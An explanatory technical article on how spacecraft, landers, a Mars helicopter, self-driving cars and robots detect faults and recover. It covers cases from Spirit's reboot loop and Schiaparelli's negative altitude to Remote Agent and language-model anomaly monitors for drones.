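JPL's guidance does not usually require fault protection to cover design errors or operators' mistakes, although it allows designers to cover them. In practice, automatic responses have helped with both.

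### The Spirit rover's reboot loop

NASA's Spirit rover landed on Mars on 4 January 2004. On 21 January, the rover's 18th Martian day (sol), its signal dropped out during a routine session. The operators first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia. For the next two days they received only signals with no data.

*The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, who led the work on the rover's flight software and fault protection, traces the cause to the software that managed Spirit's files. The rover stored its files in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, and kept an index of them in working memory. Deleting files did not shrink the index. One wrong setting let the index grow until it used up all the free working memory. Because of another wrong setting, the program that asked for more memory then froze instead of reporting an error.

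A monitor detected the frozen program and restarted the computer. A restart would have cleared a temporary error, but the software rebuilt the index from flash memory at every start, so it soon ran out of memory again. Spirit restarted more than 130 times before engineers regained control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*.

The frozen program had also locked the file system, which the rover needed to close before it could turn itself off. Spirit therefore stayed awake at night and drained its batteries:

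| Response | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the computer | Clear a software error | The error returned |
| Load the other copy of the software | Get round a damaged copy | Both copies read the same files |
| Shut down for the night | Save power | The procedure waited indefinitely for the locked file system |
| Shut down because of low power | Save the batteries | It used the same procedure and failed too |
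| Disconnect the batteries by hardware | Stop them from draining completely | It worked, and Spirit woke when the Sun reached its panels |

The last response succeeded because it did not depend on the software that had failed.

When an error recurred during start-up, the software also waited 15 minutes or an hour before the next restart, so that engineers had time to intervene. On sol 21 they sent a command to start without the flash file system. The designers had taken this "crippled mode" from an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder, and Reeves and Neilson believe that Spirit might well have been lost without it.

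Crippled mode ended whenever the rover lost power, so the engineers had to resend the command every morning. They also invented a way to collect diagnostic data without the flash files. After deleting files left over from the flight to Mars, they erased the flash memory one small section at a time, checking after each one that both copies of the rover's software were intact. Normal science resumed on sol 33. New software in April made the rover enter crippled mode by itself after repeated restarts and limited the wait for a locked file system.

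The team did not foresee the loop, but some of its developers knew that the index could keep taking up more memory. They had planned to study this but never finished, because the project had only three years from concept to launch. Data from a test before the landing showed the free memory shrinking, but nobody analysed them until after the trouble on Mars.

### Deep Space 1's star tracker

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technology, including the Remote Agent planning software. The spacecraft had one star tracker, a camera that uses the pattern of stars to determine which way the craft is facing. On 11 November 1999, after the main mission had ended, the tracker stopped working.

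According to *The Deep Space 1 Extended Mission* (Rayman and Varghese, 2001), the project knew the star tracker might fail but could not afford a spare, and had always regarded losing the tracker as the end of the mission. Nobody had prepared a way to continue without it. When it failed, the fault protection turned it off and on twice, then used a simpler sensor to point the craft at the Sun and left the craft rotating once an hour. The craft had power and could receive commands in this state, which gave the engineers months to work on the problem.

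The engineers first had to point the main antenna at Earth, since the low-gain antenna was too slow for a full diagnosis. The Sun sensor gave the direction of the Sun, but the craft could be at any angle of roll around that line. On 14 January 2000, Earth and the Sun were 34.3 degrees apart as seen from the craft. The engineers commanded it to tilt the antenna 34.3 degrees away from the Sun and rotate around the Sun line once every 45 minutes, so that the antenna traced a circle on the sky that passed through Earth. The signal received on the ground rose and fell on each turn, and the engineers used the timing of two peaks to predict the next.

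The antenna moved across the sky at

(360° / 45 minutes) × sin 34.3° ≈ 4.5° a minute.

Its beam was about 8 degrees wide, so Earth was inside it for less than two minutes per turn. That was long enough for one command, which had to leave Earth almost 14 minutes earlier. The command made the craft stop turning and rotate back by an amount the engineers had worked out beforehand. They then needed to correct the pointing only about once every two hours.

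This method could keep the antenna pointed at Earth, but it could not aim the ion engine at a comet, so the engineers used the science camera as a replacement star tracker. The camera covered about 1/140 as much sky as the tracker and produced a picture roughly every half minute, whereas the tracker had sent four readings a second. In most directions, the camera's view would have contained no star bright enough to use, so the engineers chose directions where it would contain exactly one and used gyroscopes for the turns between them. They divided the remaining route into about ten stretches of thrust, each with its own guide star.

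The team designed and tested the new software in four months, loaded it onto Deep Space 1 by radio and restarted regular thrusting on 28 June. They had rated the plan's chance of success as low, but NASA approved it because the craft had already achieved its main goals. The lost months of thrust meant the craft could visit only one of the two planned comets, Borrelly, which it flew past in September 2001.

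### New Horizons before Pluto

On 4 July 2015, ten days before New Horizons was due to pass Pluto, its main computer was compressing science data when a large set of commands arrived from Earth. Doing both at once overloaded the computer, according to Science News' *New Horizons recovers from overload, is on track for Pluto flyby* (2015). The spacecraft switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode.

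Controllers lost contact at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to *Pluto Probe Suffers Glitch 10 Days Before Epic Flyby*. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so the automatic response restored contact before any command sent after the loss could have arrived.

NASA's investigation found no hardware or software fault and traced the problem to a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in the commands. The computer could handle each job separately, but the planners had missed what would happen when the jobs overlapped.

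The engineers had much less to invent than the Deep Space 1 team, but they could not delay the flyby. They had three days to devise a recovery that would let the nine-day flyby programme start on 7 July. A question and its answer took about nine hours, so they had time for only eight exchanges. They succeeded but lost 30 observations. That was less than 1 percent of the science planned for 4 to 16 July, according to I-Connect007's *NASA's New Horizons on Track for Pluto Flyby*.

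A three-day stop during the flyby would have prevented the most valuable observations, so for that period the team had set the computer to restart and resume its programme within about seven minutes instead of entering safe mode. They also scheduled the highest-priority observations twice, far enough apart that one restart could not spoil both, according to The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*.

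### What safe mode costs

Spacecraft commonly enter safe mode. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) use a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary spacecraft, an average of about 11 each. Normal science work generally stops until people take the spacecraft out of safe mode, even if a false alarm triggered it.

The timing of a safe mode can matter more than its length. In July 1999, before its tracker failed, Deep Space 1 was about 16 hours from the asteroid Braille when a software bug put it into safe mode, and it missed a chance to correct its course. Engineers restored the spacecraft in time for the next correction, but they had only three navigation pictures to work with instead of 16. Rayman and Varghese report that it passed the asteroid at a distance of 28 km instead of the planned 15 km.

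As with the detectors on cars, looser limits and longer counts reduce false triggers but delay the response to real trouble. For the most drastic responses, such as an irreversible switch to spare hardware, JPL's guidance requires two independent measurements to agree if one bad sensor could otherwise cause a false alarm. But if one of the two sensors is stuck at a normal reading, the response may not start when it is needed. JPL also wants engineers to be able to change limits from the ground without rewriting the software, since they learn more about the craft as it flies.

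Responses can also interfere with one another. When Spirit restarted, its software lost track of where the main antenna was pointing, so the next scheduled session with that antenna failed. A separate response to radio faults then switched the rover to an emergency data rate. Each response had worked as designed, but together they made the original problem harder for engineers to diagnose, because a restart alone would not have changed the data rate.

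Fault protection usually assumes that only one fault occurs at a time. Morgan explains that the software treats further alarms during a response as symptoms of the first fault, which keeps its behaviour predictable. But if there really are two faults, the software may not respond to the second until later. In *Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments*, Fesq proposes adding onboard diagnosis so that a craft could deal with more problems without entering safe mode. That would save observing time, but a wrong diagnosis could lead to a wrong repair.

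Safe mode can destroy a spacecraft by pointing it the wrong way. According to doc.surf's *Safe mode in spacecraft*, Mars Global Surveyor entered safe mode in November 2006 at an angle to the Sun that overheated and ruined its batteries.

Too little sunlight is just as dangerous. NASA launched Lunar Trailblazer, a small Moon orbiter, on 26 February 2025 and lost contact the next day. The little data it had sent showed that its solar panels were not facing the Sun properly, so its batteries had run down. Observers on the ground found it spinning slowly as it drifted away. Engineers hoped the panels would catch enough sunlight to restart the radio, but they never regained contact, and NASA ended the mission on 31 July.

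## Landing and flying when stopping is not possible

Safe mode works for a coasting spacecraft because the spacecraft has time to wait. A lander that shuts off its engine falls, and one that hovers soon runs out of fuel. A spacecraft arriving at a planet must fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit, or it will fly past. A helicopter has to keep flying until it lands. These machines must keep steering even when some of their information is missing or wrong.

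### How a lander estimates its altitude

Most landers combine two kinds of measurement. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) senses acceleration and rotation. Software adds these up to get the craft's position, speed and attitude (the direction it faces), but small errors accumulate over time. A radar or laser altimeter measures the distance to the ground directly, but it has a limited range and can give false readings.

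An estimator, often a type called a Kalman filter, combines the two many times a second. A simplified version for altitude has four steps:

1. **Predict.** The software uses the IMU to calculate the new altitude, ĥ = h + vΔt + ½aΔt². Here h is the last altitude, v the vertical speed, a the vertical acceleration and Δt the time since the last step.
2. **Compare.** It subtracts the prediction from the altimeter's reading z to get the difference r = z − ĥ.
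3. **Test.** It accepts the reading only if |r| ≤ k√(σ_p² + σ_z²), where σ_p and σ_z are the typical errors of the prediction and the altimeter, and engineers choose k.
4. **Correct.** If the reading passes, the new altitude is ĥ + Kr, where K = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_z²).

As an invented example, suppose the predicted altitude is 2,000 metres, σ_p is 100 metres, σ_z is 20 metres and k is 5. The limit is then 5 × 102 = 510 metres. A reading of 2,080 metres passes, and since K is 0.96, the estimate moves to 2,077 metres.

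Now suppose the reading is 5,000 metres because the lander has just crossed the edge of a 3,000-metre cliff. The reading is correct, but it differs from the prediction by almost six times the limit, so the software rejects it. It rejects the next readings too, because they also differ from the prediction by about 3,000 metres. When the estimated altitude reaches zero, the lander is still 3,000 metres above the ground.

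Many estimators increase σ_p while they are accepting no readings, which gradually widens the limit. If σ_p grows by 2 metres a second, the true readings will pass after about 250 seconds. But a lander descending at an average of 20 metres a second would reach an estimated altitude of zero after 100 seconds.

Removing the test would also be dangerous, because one false reading of 5,000 metres would move the estimate to about 4,885 metres. A better rule might accept a large jump if the readings after it fall at the rate the IMU predicts. This rule would accept the jump at the cliff and reject random noise, but it would also accept readings from a faulty altimeter that always reads 3,000 metres too high. Alternatively, the software could use a map that includes the cliff, so that the predicted distance to the ground jumps as well.

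### Hakuto-R at the crater rim

The Japanese company ispace lost its first Hakuto-R lander in this way on 26 April 2023. As the lander crossed a crater rim, its measured altitude rose by about 3 km. According to ispace (2023), the software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the altimeter from then on. Mehta points out in *Moon Monday #129* that the laser altimeter had measured the drop in the terrain correctly.

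The lander slowed to less than 1 metre a second, as planned, but it was about 5 km above the ground. It sank slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. A fall from 5 km on the Moon takes about 79 seconds and ends at about 127 metres a second. The rim accounts for only about 3 km of the altitude error, and ispace did not explain the rest in its announcement.

The company had added the filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed. It then moved the landing site to Atlas crater after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. According to Deccan Herald, Atlas is more than 50 miles wide and ispace considered it a more interesting destination. Maps of the Moon already showed the crater's rim, so the designers could have foreseen the jump.

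The software could also have treated a long-overdue touchdown as evidence that its altitude estimate was wrong, and reset the estimate using the altimeter. At under 1 metre a second, the lander would have needed more than 80 minutes to descend the last 5 km. Engineers would have to design such a rule carefully, because a broken contact sensor could trigger it on a lander already on the ground.

### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

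Schiaparelli, a test lander from the European Space Agency (ESA), had a correct altimeter reading too, but its software combined the reading with a wrong attitude. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, reports the findings of the inquiry board. The times below are from 19 October 2016:

| Time (UTC) | What happened | What the software calculated |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute sequence starts, and the craft soon swings faster than its IMU can measure | The craft has turned almost upside down |
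| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on and works correctly | The craft is below the ground |
| 14:46:46 | The radar and IMU have disagreed for more than five seconds | Landing requires the radar, so its data must be used |
| 14:46:49 | The craft releases its parachute | It is low enough to do so |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start | The final descent has begun |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop at an altitude of about 3.7 km | The craft needs no more braking |
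| 14:47:28 | The craft hits the ground at about 150 metres a second | It has already landed |

When the craft turned too fast for the IMU to measure, the unit raised a warning flag. While the flag was up, the software treated the craft as turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was really swinging back and forth. Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which at 150 degrees a second, for example, would add only about 2 degrees of error. The actual error reached about 165 degrees, which would take more than a second to build up at that rate.

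The software then calculated altitude as the measured distance multiplied by the cosine of the craft's angle from vertical. For a radar beam along the craft's axis,

3.7 km × cos 165° ≈ −3.6 km.

The Schiaparelli lander shut off its thrusters based on its total energy, mgh + ½mv². With its estimated altitude, h, at −3.6 km, that total was negative at any speed below about 160 metres a second. The thrusters therefore fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

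The designers had planned for a faulty radar but not for an error in the calculated attitude. The board pointed out that the calculated attitude was clearly impossible, because the radar was receiving echoes from the ground. The board believed the craft could still have landed if the software had used the radar to correct the calculation. It recommended checks that would reject a negative altitude, or a change from 3.7 km to below zero within one second.

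The violent swinging should not have been a surprise either. ESA's parachute model left out changes in the canopy's open area, which alone could explain the fast rotation. When JPL ran a more detailed model after the crash, many of the simulated descents exceeded the IMU's limit. Running ESA's original simulation more times would not have revealed the effect of these changes, because its model did not include them.

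A successful landing can leave serious design errors undiscovered. The board concluded that Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, and that nobody would then have discovered the other weaknesses.

Always trusting the altimeter would have helped Hakuto-R but not Schiaparelli, whose software did use its radar altimeter. The two landers needed different checks. Software can safely reject a negative altitude because it is physically impossible, but it needs more evidence before treating a sudden 3 km increase as a sensor fault, because such a jump is unusual but possible.

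### Ingenuity over featureless sand

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars on 18 January 2024, during its 72nd flight, because its camera had too little to track. The helicopter estimated its speed by following pebbles and other features on the ground, and few were visible on the steep sand ripples below. JPL had designed this system for up to five flights over flat, pebbly terrain, but the helicopter kept flying for almost three years.

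According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the flight was a short vertical hop in which Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough surface features. The helicopter was on the ground by 32 seconds, and photographs suggest it landed with high sideways speed. The impact probably made it pitch and roll so suddenly that all four rotor blades snapped.

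A small calculation shows how quickly such an error can grow. Suppose the software is wrong about the helicopter's tilt by 1 degree. It will then mistake part of Martian gravity for sideways acceleration:

3.71 × sin 1° ≈ 0.065 metres per second squared.

After 12 seconds without camera data, the speed estimate is wrong by about 0.8 metres per second. Ingenuity was designed to touch down with a sideways speed of no more than about 0.5 metres per second.

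The navigation system began having trouble on Flight 70, and on Flight 71 the helicopter made an emergency landing while moving sideways at about 2.5 metres a second, according to SpaceNews. It showed no obvious damage, so the team ordered Flight 72 to determine the helicopter's location. Investigators could not rule out hidden damage from the Flight 71 landing, which might have caused the blades to break just before touchdown on Flight 72.

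Ingenuity could wait on the ground but not in the air, so the best time to respond to the featureless terrain was before takeoff. The team could also reasonably take some risks with the craft because it had already flown more than 30 times as far as planned.

### Apollo 11's spare computing time

Apollo 11 landed safely on 20 July 1969 even though its landing computer was overloaded. A fault in the connection to the rendezvous radar sent the computer a rapid stream of requests to update its counters. Each request took one memory cycle, according to *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms*, a memo written after the landing. Together, the requests used about 13 percent of the computer's time (Eyles, 2004, *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*).

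The computer ran out of temporary storage because new jobs started faster than earlier ones finished, according to MIT News. It raised an alarm and restarted. This happened five times, at 316, 356, 552, 578 and 594 seconds after the powered descent began.

Each restart kept the essential jobs and dropped those that the programmers had not protected, including a display the crew had requested. Early in the descent, this freed enough computer time. Later, when the software also had to let the commander choose a new landing spot, the essential jobs alone left less than 10 percent of the computer's time free. The radar fault took up 13 percent, so the restarts could no longer free enough time. Neil Armstrong then reduced the load by switching the autopilot from automatic control to holding the craft's attitude.

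The spare capacity was enough for the first two alarms, but the later ones also needed a person's help. A robotic lander with the same problem would have to drop less important functions by itself. The restarts worked because the computer immediately resumed guiding the craft, whereas the Spirit rover kept hitting the same error when it restarted.

### Chandrayaan-3's wider margins

India's Chandrayaan-2 lander crashed in September 2019. S. Somanath, head of the Indian space agency ISRO in 2023, blamed a build-up of errors during the descent, including higher thrust than expected from the braking engines. The craft had to turn quickly to correct its course, but its software limited how fast it could turn. It also had to reach a site only 500 metres square, so it kept speeding up even when it was close to the ground, according to Rediff (2023). The mission would have succeeded if any one of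 the three main errors had been avoided, according to an ISRO account in Science Chronicle (2025).

For Chandrayaan-3, ISRO adopted what Somanath called a "failure-based design". Engineers simulated failures of sensors, engines, algorithms and calculations, and programmed responses to them, according to NDTV. They also removed the restriction on turning. According to ETV Bharat's *Why ISRO opted for 'failed design' for Chandrayaan-3?*, the new landing area measured 4 km by 2.5 km, making it 40 times as large as the previous one. The lander would aim for a particular point but could land anywhere in the area if something went wrong.

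According to CAPS India, the lander carried extra fuel to reach another site, stronger legs and a laser instrument for measuring its speed. Deccan Herald reports that ISRO used pictures from orbit to choose the site, so the lander only had to look for boulders more than 30 cm across. It landed successfully on 23 August 2023, but we can't tell from one success which changes mattered, or whether the older design would have failed under the same conditions.

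### Resilience and Athena

In June 2025, ispace lost its second lander, Resilience. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that the company's software corrections had worked, but this time the altimeter failed. The altimeter gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile above the ground, according to Sookdeo's *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* (2025).

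The last data showed Resilience 193 metres up and moving at 42 metres a second, according to Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing*. If it was heading straight down, it would have hit the ground in less than five seconds without braking. To stop in time, it would have needed to slow by about 4.6 metres per second every second while also countering the Moon's gravity.

ispace (2025) concluded that the altimeter had probably deteriorated during the flight or had never worked as well as expected. It was a different model from the one on the first lander, because the supplier had stopped making that one, according to jatan.space. An outside review looked beyond the broken part. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists its recommendations, which include better choice of suppliers, more testing and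 better fault detection. The reviewers also recommended terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander compares pictures of the ground with an onboard map.

The American company Intuitive Machines had altimeter trouble on both of its landers. The first tipped over in February 2024. The second, Athena, hit the Moon too fast on 6 March 2025 and ended up on its side in a crater 20 metres wide, according to LROC's *IM-2 Athena Seen Obliquely*.

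Athena's team noticed noise in the altimeter readings on the final approach and hoped it would fade as the lander neared the ground, but it lasted until touchdown, according to a team member quoted in The Space Bucket's *The Athena Lunar Lander Couldn’t Measure Its Distance From The Surface*. The same person said that crater tracking was working better than expected, but the company's chief executive later named it as one of three causes of the failure to land upright, along with the altimeter noise and the polar terrain and lighting. The navigation system used pictures taken from 100 km up, which did not accurately show how craters would look from lower down in polar light, according to Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025).

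For its third lander, the company is adding different types of altimeter, a speed sensor that does not depend on light, and a larger database of craters. None of these changes has been tested in flight yet. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reports that NASA had hoped for up to four robotic landings by American companies in 2026, but none of the landers had launched by late October, and three had slipped to 2027. China also postponed its Chang'e-7 lander. The fourth American lander, Griffin-1, was still waiting to launch in mid-November (Jspace News, *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next*, 2026).

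### What the protections cost

These cases suggest several ways to help a lander survive a surprise:

| Design choice | What it helps with | How it can fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several types of altimeter | A failed or noisy sensor | Two sensors disagree, and the software picks the wrong one | Equipment, mass and testing |
| Limits on plausible values | Impossible results, such as a negative altitude | The software rejects a true reading | Little mass, but many more tests |
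| A wider landing zone | Errors in thrust or navigation | The zone contains more hazards | Fewer suitable sites |
| Onboard maps and hazard detection | Cliffs, craters and boulders | Shadows or featureless ground | Sensors, computing power and surveys from orbit |
| A way to abort or change site | An unsafe landing spot | The lander has too little fuel or a wrong altitude | Fuel, which takes mass from the payload |
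| Spare computing time | An unexpected workload | New functions use up the spare time | A faster computer or fewer functions |

ispace expected new sensors and extra tests to add up to 1.5 billion yen, about $10 million, to the cost of its next two missions. Intuitive Machines expected only a "slight cost increase" from buying more sensors, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2’s Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025). Schiaparelli's managers had gone the other way. They gave up backup electronics because money was short, and the inquiry board found that schedule pressure then encouraged shortcuts in fault protection.

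The mass of extra fuel is easier to estimate. If a lander has mass m and its engine expels gas at speed u, a change in speed of Δv requires

fuel = m(1 − e^(−Δv/u)).

Hovering over the Moon for an extra minute uses as much fuel as a speed change of 1.62 × 60 ≈ 97 metres a second. For a 1,000 kg lander with an exhaust speed of 3,000 metres a second, that is about 32 kg of fuel. Carrying this fuel to the Moon takes still more fuel or means a smaller payload.

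A full abort requires much more. Apollo's crews could fire a separate ascent stage and return to orbit, but most robotic landers have no such stage. After starting their final descent, these landers can usually change only where they land. Extra fuel helps only if the software has a good estimate of the altitude. Hakuto-R, for example, ran out of fuel while descending slowly, 5 km above the ground.

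## Replanning and learning during operation

Pulling over, entering safe mode and landing early all protect a machine by making it give up its task, at least for a while. Some systems try to carry on instead. They work out what has changed and make a new plan, or they learn an action they lacked. These methods have had very different amounts of testing:

| Method | What changes during operation | Where the main figures come from | Most realistic test |
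|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and planning from a model | The plan | A spacecraft in flight | The same flight, with simulated faults |
| Switching between prepared routines | Which routine is in control | A simulator | A drive past three obstacles on a real road |
| Learning a missing action | The set of actions | A computer game | The same game |
| Language-model monitors | The choice of fallback | Simulators and written scenarios | Drones and a four-legged robot |
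| Driving models that reason in words | The planned path | A simulator | Drives in a city |

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Spacecraft usually follow a timed list of commands from Earth. In May 1999, NASA instead let a program called Remote Agent operate parts of Deep Space 1 from a short list of goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule that obeyed the craft's rules, such as not taking pictures while the engine was thrusting. An executive broke each task into commands. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the craft's parts.

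Suppose the executive commands the camera to switch on:

1. **Predict.** Livingstone uses its model to work out what the sensors should show. The power switch should read "on" and the camera should draw current.
2. **Diagnose.** If the readings differ, Livingstone looks for the likeliest fault that would explain them. If the switch reads "off" but the camera is drawing current, the switch sensor has probably failed.
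3. **Repair.** Livingstone finds the cheapest way to reach the required state, such as repeating the command or resetting the device. The schedule has some slack, so the rest of the plan can continue.
4. **Replan.** If every repair fails, the executive discards the plan and puts the craft on standby. The planner then makes a new plan that achieves as many goals as possible without the camera.

Livingstone could diagnose a combination of faults that nobody had written a rule for, as long as its model included each fault. But a new plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute, which is acceptable for a coasting spacecraft but too slow for a car in traffic.

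Remote Agent took control on 17 May and dealt with all the simulated failures that engineers had arranged. For example, it made a new plan after a camera switch failed, and it changed to other thrusters when one stuck in the "off" position, according to SpaceDaily.

The spacecraft also faced three problems that nobody had staged. First, its file of target asteroids differed from the one used in the ground tests, so the planner had to search for longer than expected, but it found a valid plan.

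The second surprise, on the morning of 18 May, stopped the experiment. Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule because two parts of the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The deadlock could happen only if one part interrupted the other at exactly the wrong moment, and it had never occurred in more than 300 hours of ground testing, according to Havelund, Lowry and colleagues in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

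Two years earlier, they had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive. A program there went to sleep after checking for new events and finding none, so it missed any event that arrived between the check and the sleep. They found it by model checking, in which a computer goes through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the code. Each check took 20 seconds or less, but writing the simplified version took 12 person-weeks. They had not applied the method to the code that failed in flight.

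By then Remote Agent had met about 70 percent of its test objectives. Engineers quickly wrote a fix, but the project's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur. Overnight, the team instead prepared a six-hour run that met the remaining objectives on 21 May. The third surprise came during that run, when a lost sensor message left Remote Agent with a harmless error in its record of the engine's state.

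Remote Agent therefore met all its objectives, but these mostly concerned situations its designers had planned for. The deadlock and the lost message were both software problems. Livingstone's model covered the spacecraft's hardware, so people had to diagnose the deadlock.

### Switching between prepared routines

A single model of everything a car might meet soon becomes too large to use. In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues give the example of a route with 30 junctions and three kinds of obstacle, which would need more than a million states. They instead use a main routine that drives the route as if there were no obstacles, and separate handlers that take over when the car meets a parked car, a vehicle that keeps stopping and starting, or something unpredictable, such as an animal. Another handler passes control to a human driver.

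The car stores a probability for each kind of obstacle, e, and updates it after each observation, o. If the obstacle stays the same kind of thing, the update is

new P(e) = P(o | e) × old P(e) / Σ P(o | e′) × old P(e′),

where the sum covers every kind of obstacle. In this invented example, the car has stopped behind something, waits a few seconds and sees it move:

| Obstacle | Probability before | Chance of moving in that time | Probability after |
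|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 50% | 2% | 3% |
| Garbage truck on its round | 40% | 50% | 69% |
| Something unpredictable | 10% | 80% | 28% |

The car would have overtaken a parked car immediately, but now it should probably use the handler for stop-and-go vehicles, which overtakes cautiously. It can also wait or edge forward to learn more. It considers the drawbacks of each option as well as the probabilities.

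Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated route with three obstacles of each kind and three that the car could not recognise. When the car could call only on the human driver, it drove itself 51.4 percent of the time and handed over control 12 times. With all the handlers, it drove itself 84.3 percent of the time, handed over control three times and finished in 600 seconds instead of 750. They also showed a prototype passing a parked car, a slow car and an unpredictable pedestrian on a real road.

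The three remaining handovers were for the three unrecognised obstacles. The method therefore dealt with unrecognised obstacles by handing control to a person, but a robotaxi has no driver to take over. Svegliato and colleagues also offer a proof that the car can handle every obstacle it identifies, but the proof assumes that the car can always stop safely and wait for the obstacle to clear, which is not true in rising floodwater.

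### Learning a missing action

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a programme called SAIL-ON to develop agents that adapt to unannounced changes. Much of the work used games and simulators, where researchers can change the rules in the middle of a task. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, developed partly with DARPA funding, that learns a new action when its plan fails.

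The agent lives in a game based on Minecraft, on a grid of 12 by 12 squares, and has to make a pogo stick from wood and rubber. In one test, rubber suddenly comes only from a new kind of tree, and the agent must first place a tap in front of it. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It makes a plan from actions whose requirements and effects it knows.
2. After each action, it checks whether the expected effect has occurred. Here, it tries to extract rubber and gets none.
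3. It looks for a substitute by trial and error, trying new actions and the failed action more often than others. It receives 1,000 points for reaching a state from which it can finish the task. It loses 350 if it gets the result it wanted but has made the task impossible, perhaps by using up its wood. Every other step costs one point.
4. It saves the successful sequence as a new action and returns to its plan.

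The planner could not have solved this problem alone, because it had no term for standing one square away from a tree. Goel and colleagues compared one version of the agent with a standard method that retrains an agent from what it has already learned:

| Change in the game | Steps to adapt: RAPid-Learn | Steps to adapt: retraining | Success afterwards: RAPid-Learn | Success afterwards: retraining |
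|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber needs a new tree and a placed tap | 28,500 | Never adapted | 95% | None |
| Trees need an axe and the crafting table is on fire | 4,020 | 176,000 | 97% | 93% |
| Trees need an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 | 98,000 | 95% | 90% |
| The table is on fire and the agent must find water | 8,610 | 167,000 | 98% | 90% |
| Wood comes only from scraping trees | 6,820 | 68,600 | 86% | 93% |

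The agent needed much less practice when it kept the old plan and learned only the missing part, but this did not always give the best final result, as the last row shows. In the rubber-tree test, the new action also made a later step in the plan fail, so the agent had to learn again.

Even this much practice would be hard to get with a real robot. At one step a second, 28,500 steps would take about eight hours, and the game resets after each failed attempt, while a robot that broke its arm would have to be repaired. The agent also responds only to changes that make its plan fail, so it would not notice a change that made the plan dangerous but left it working.

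In *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*, Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) cut the learning time to less than two seconds. Their simulated car measures unfamiliarity by the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. When the error rises, the car tries different steering, throttle and brake commands and favours those that slow the rise. At 20 km/h it avoided 71 percent of collisions with objects absent from its training, such as a vending machine in the road. Random commands avoided 24 percent, and doing nothing avoided none.

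Those are weak comparisons. The car detected the obstacles from about 8 metres away on average. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it could have stopped from 20 km/h in about 5 metres. A fixed rule to brake might therefore have worked better than the learned response. Maguire and colleagues say they were testing a general principle, not trying to build the best way to avoid obstacles.

### Language models that interpret an alarm

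A language model has learned about many hazards that a particular robot has never met, so it may be able to judge whether an alarm matters. But it can take seconds to answer. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, combine a fast check with a slow one and control the robot so that it can afford to wait:

1. **Fast check.** Software turns the camera image into a short description, such as "drone on the red box". A small language model converts this into a list of numbers, and a novelty detector compares the list with those from normal flights.
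2. **Slow check.** After an alarm, a larger language model receives the description and decides whether to continue or to use one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field.
3. **Waiting safely.** Meanwhile, the controller plans a path to each fallback area and makes all the paths start in the same way.

If u is the control input, i and j are any two fallback areas, and the answer takes at most K steps, the last requirement is

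uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1.

The robot can still reach whichever fallback the model chooses. In practice, keeping the fallbacks within reach usually makes the robot slow down. Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot will reach the chosen fallback within a fixed time of the alarm. The proof assumes that the controller has an accurate model of the robot's motion, that the fallback areas are safe, and that the choice of fallback arrives in time.

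In 500 simulated drone flights, the drone always reached the area the language model had chosen. An earlier method that ignored the delay succeeded in 23 percent, and a planner that looked for a path only after detecting danger succeeded in 15 percent.

These figures do not measure whether the model chose well. In a separate test with written scenarios for a flying taxi, GPT-4 recognised 89 percent of the dangerous anomalies and would have let the taxi continue in the rest. It also called for a fallback in 10 percent of the harmless anomalies.

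Sinha and colleagues allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer in their simulation, but GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds when they measured it with the real drone's computer. The simulated drone, which averaged 2.5 metres a second, would travel about 47 metres in that time instead of 4. For the real flights they used the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took about 3 seconds. The drone ignored an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground, flew to another landing spot when a second drone occupied its intended one, and hovered when both spots were occupied. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4, but a robot that consults one over the internet can still lose its connection.

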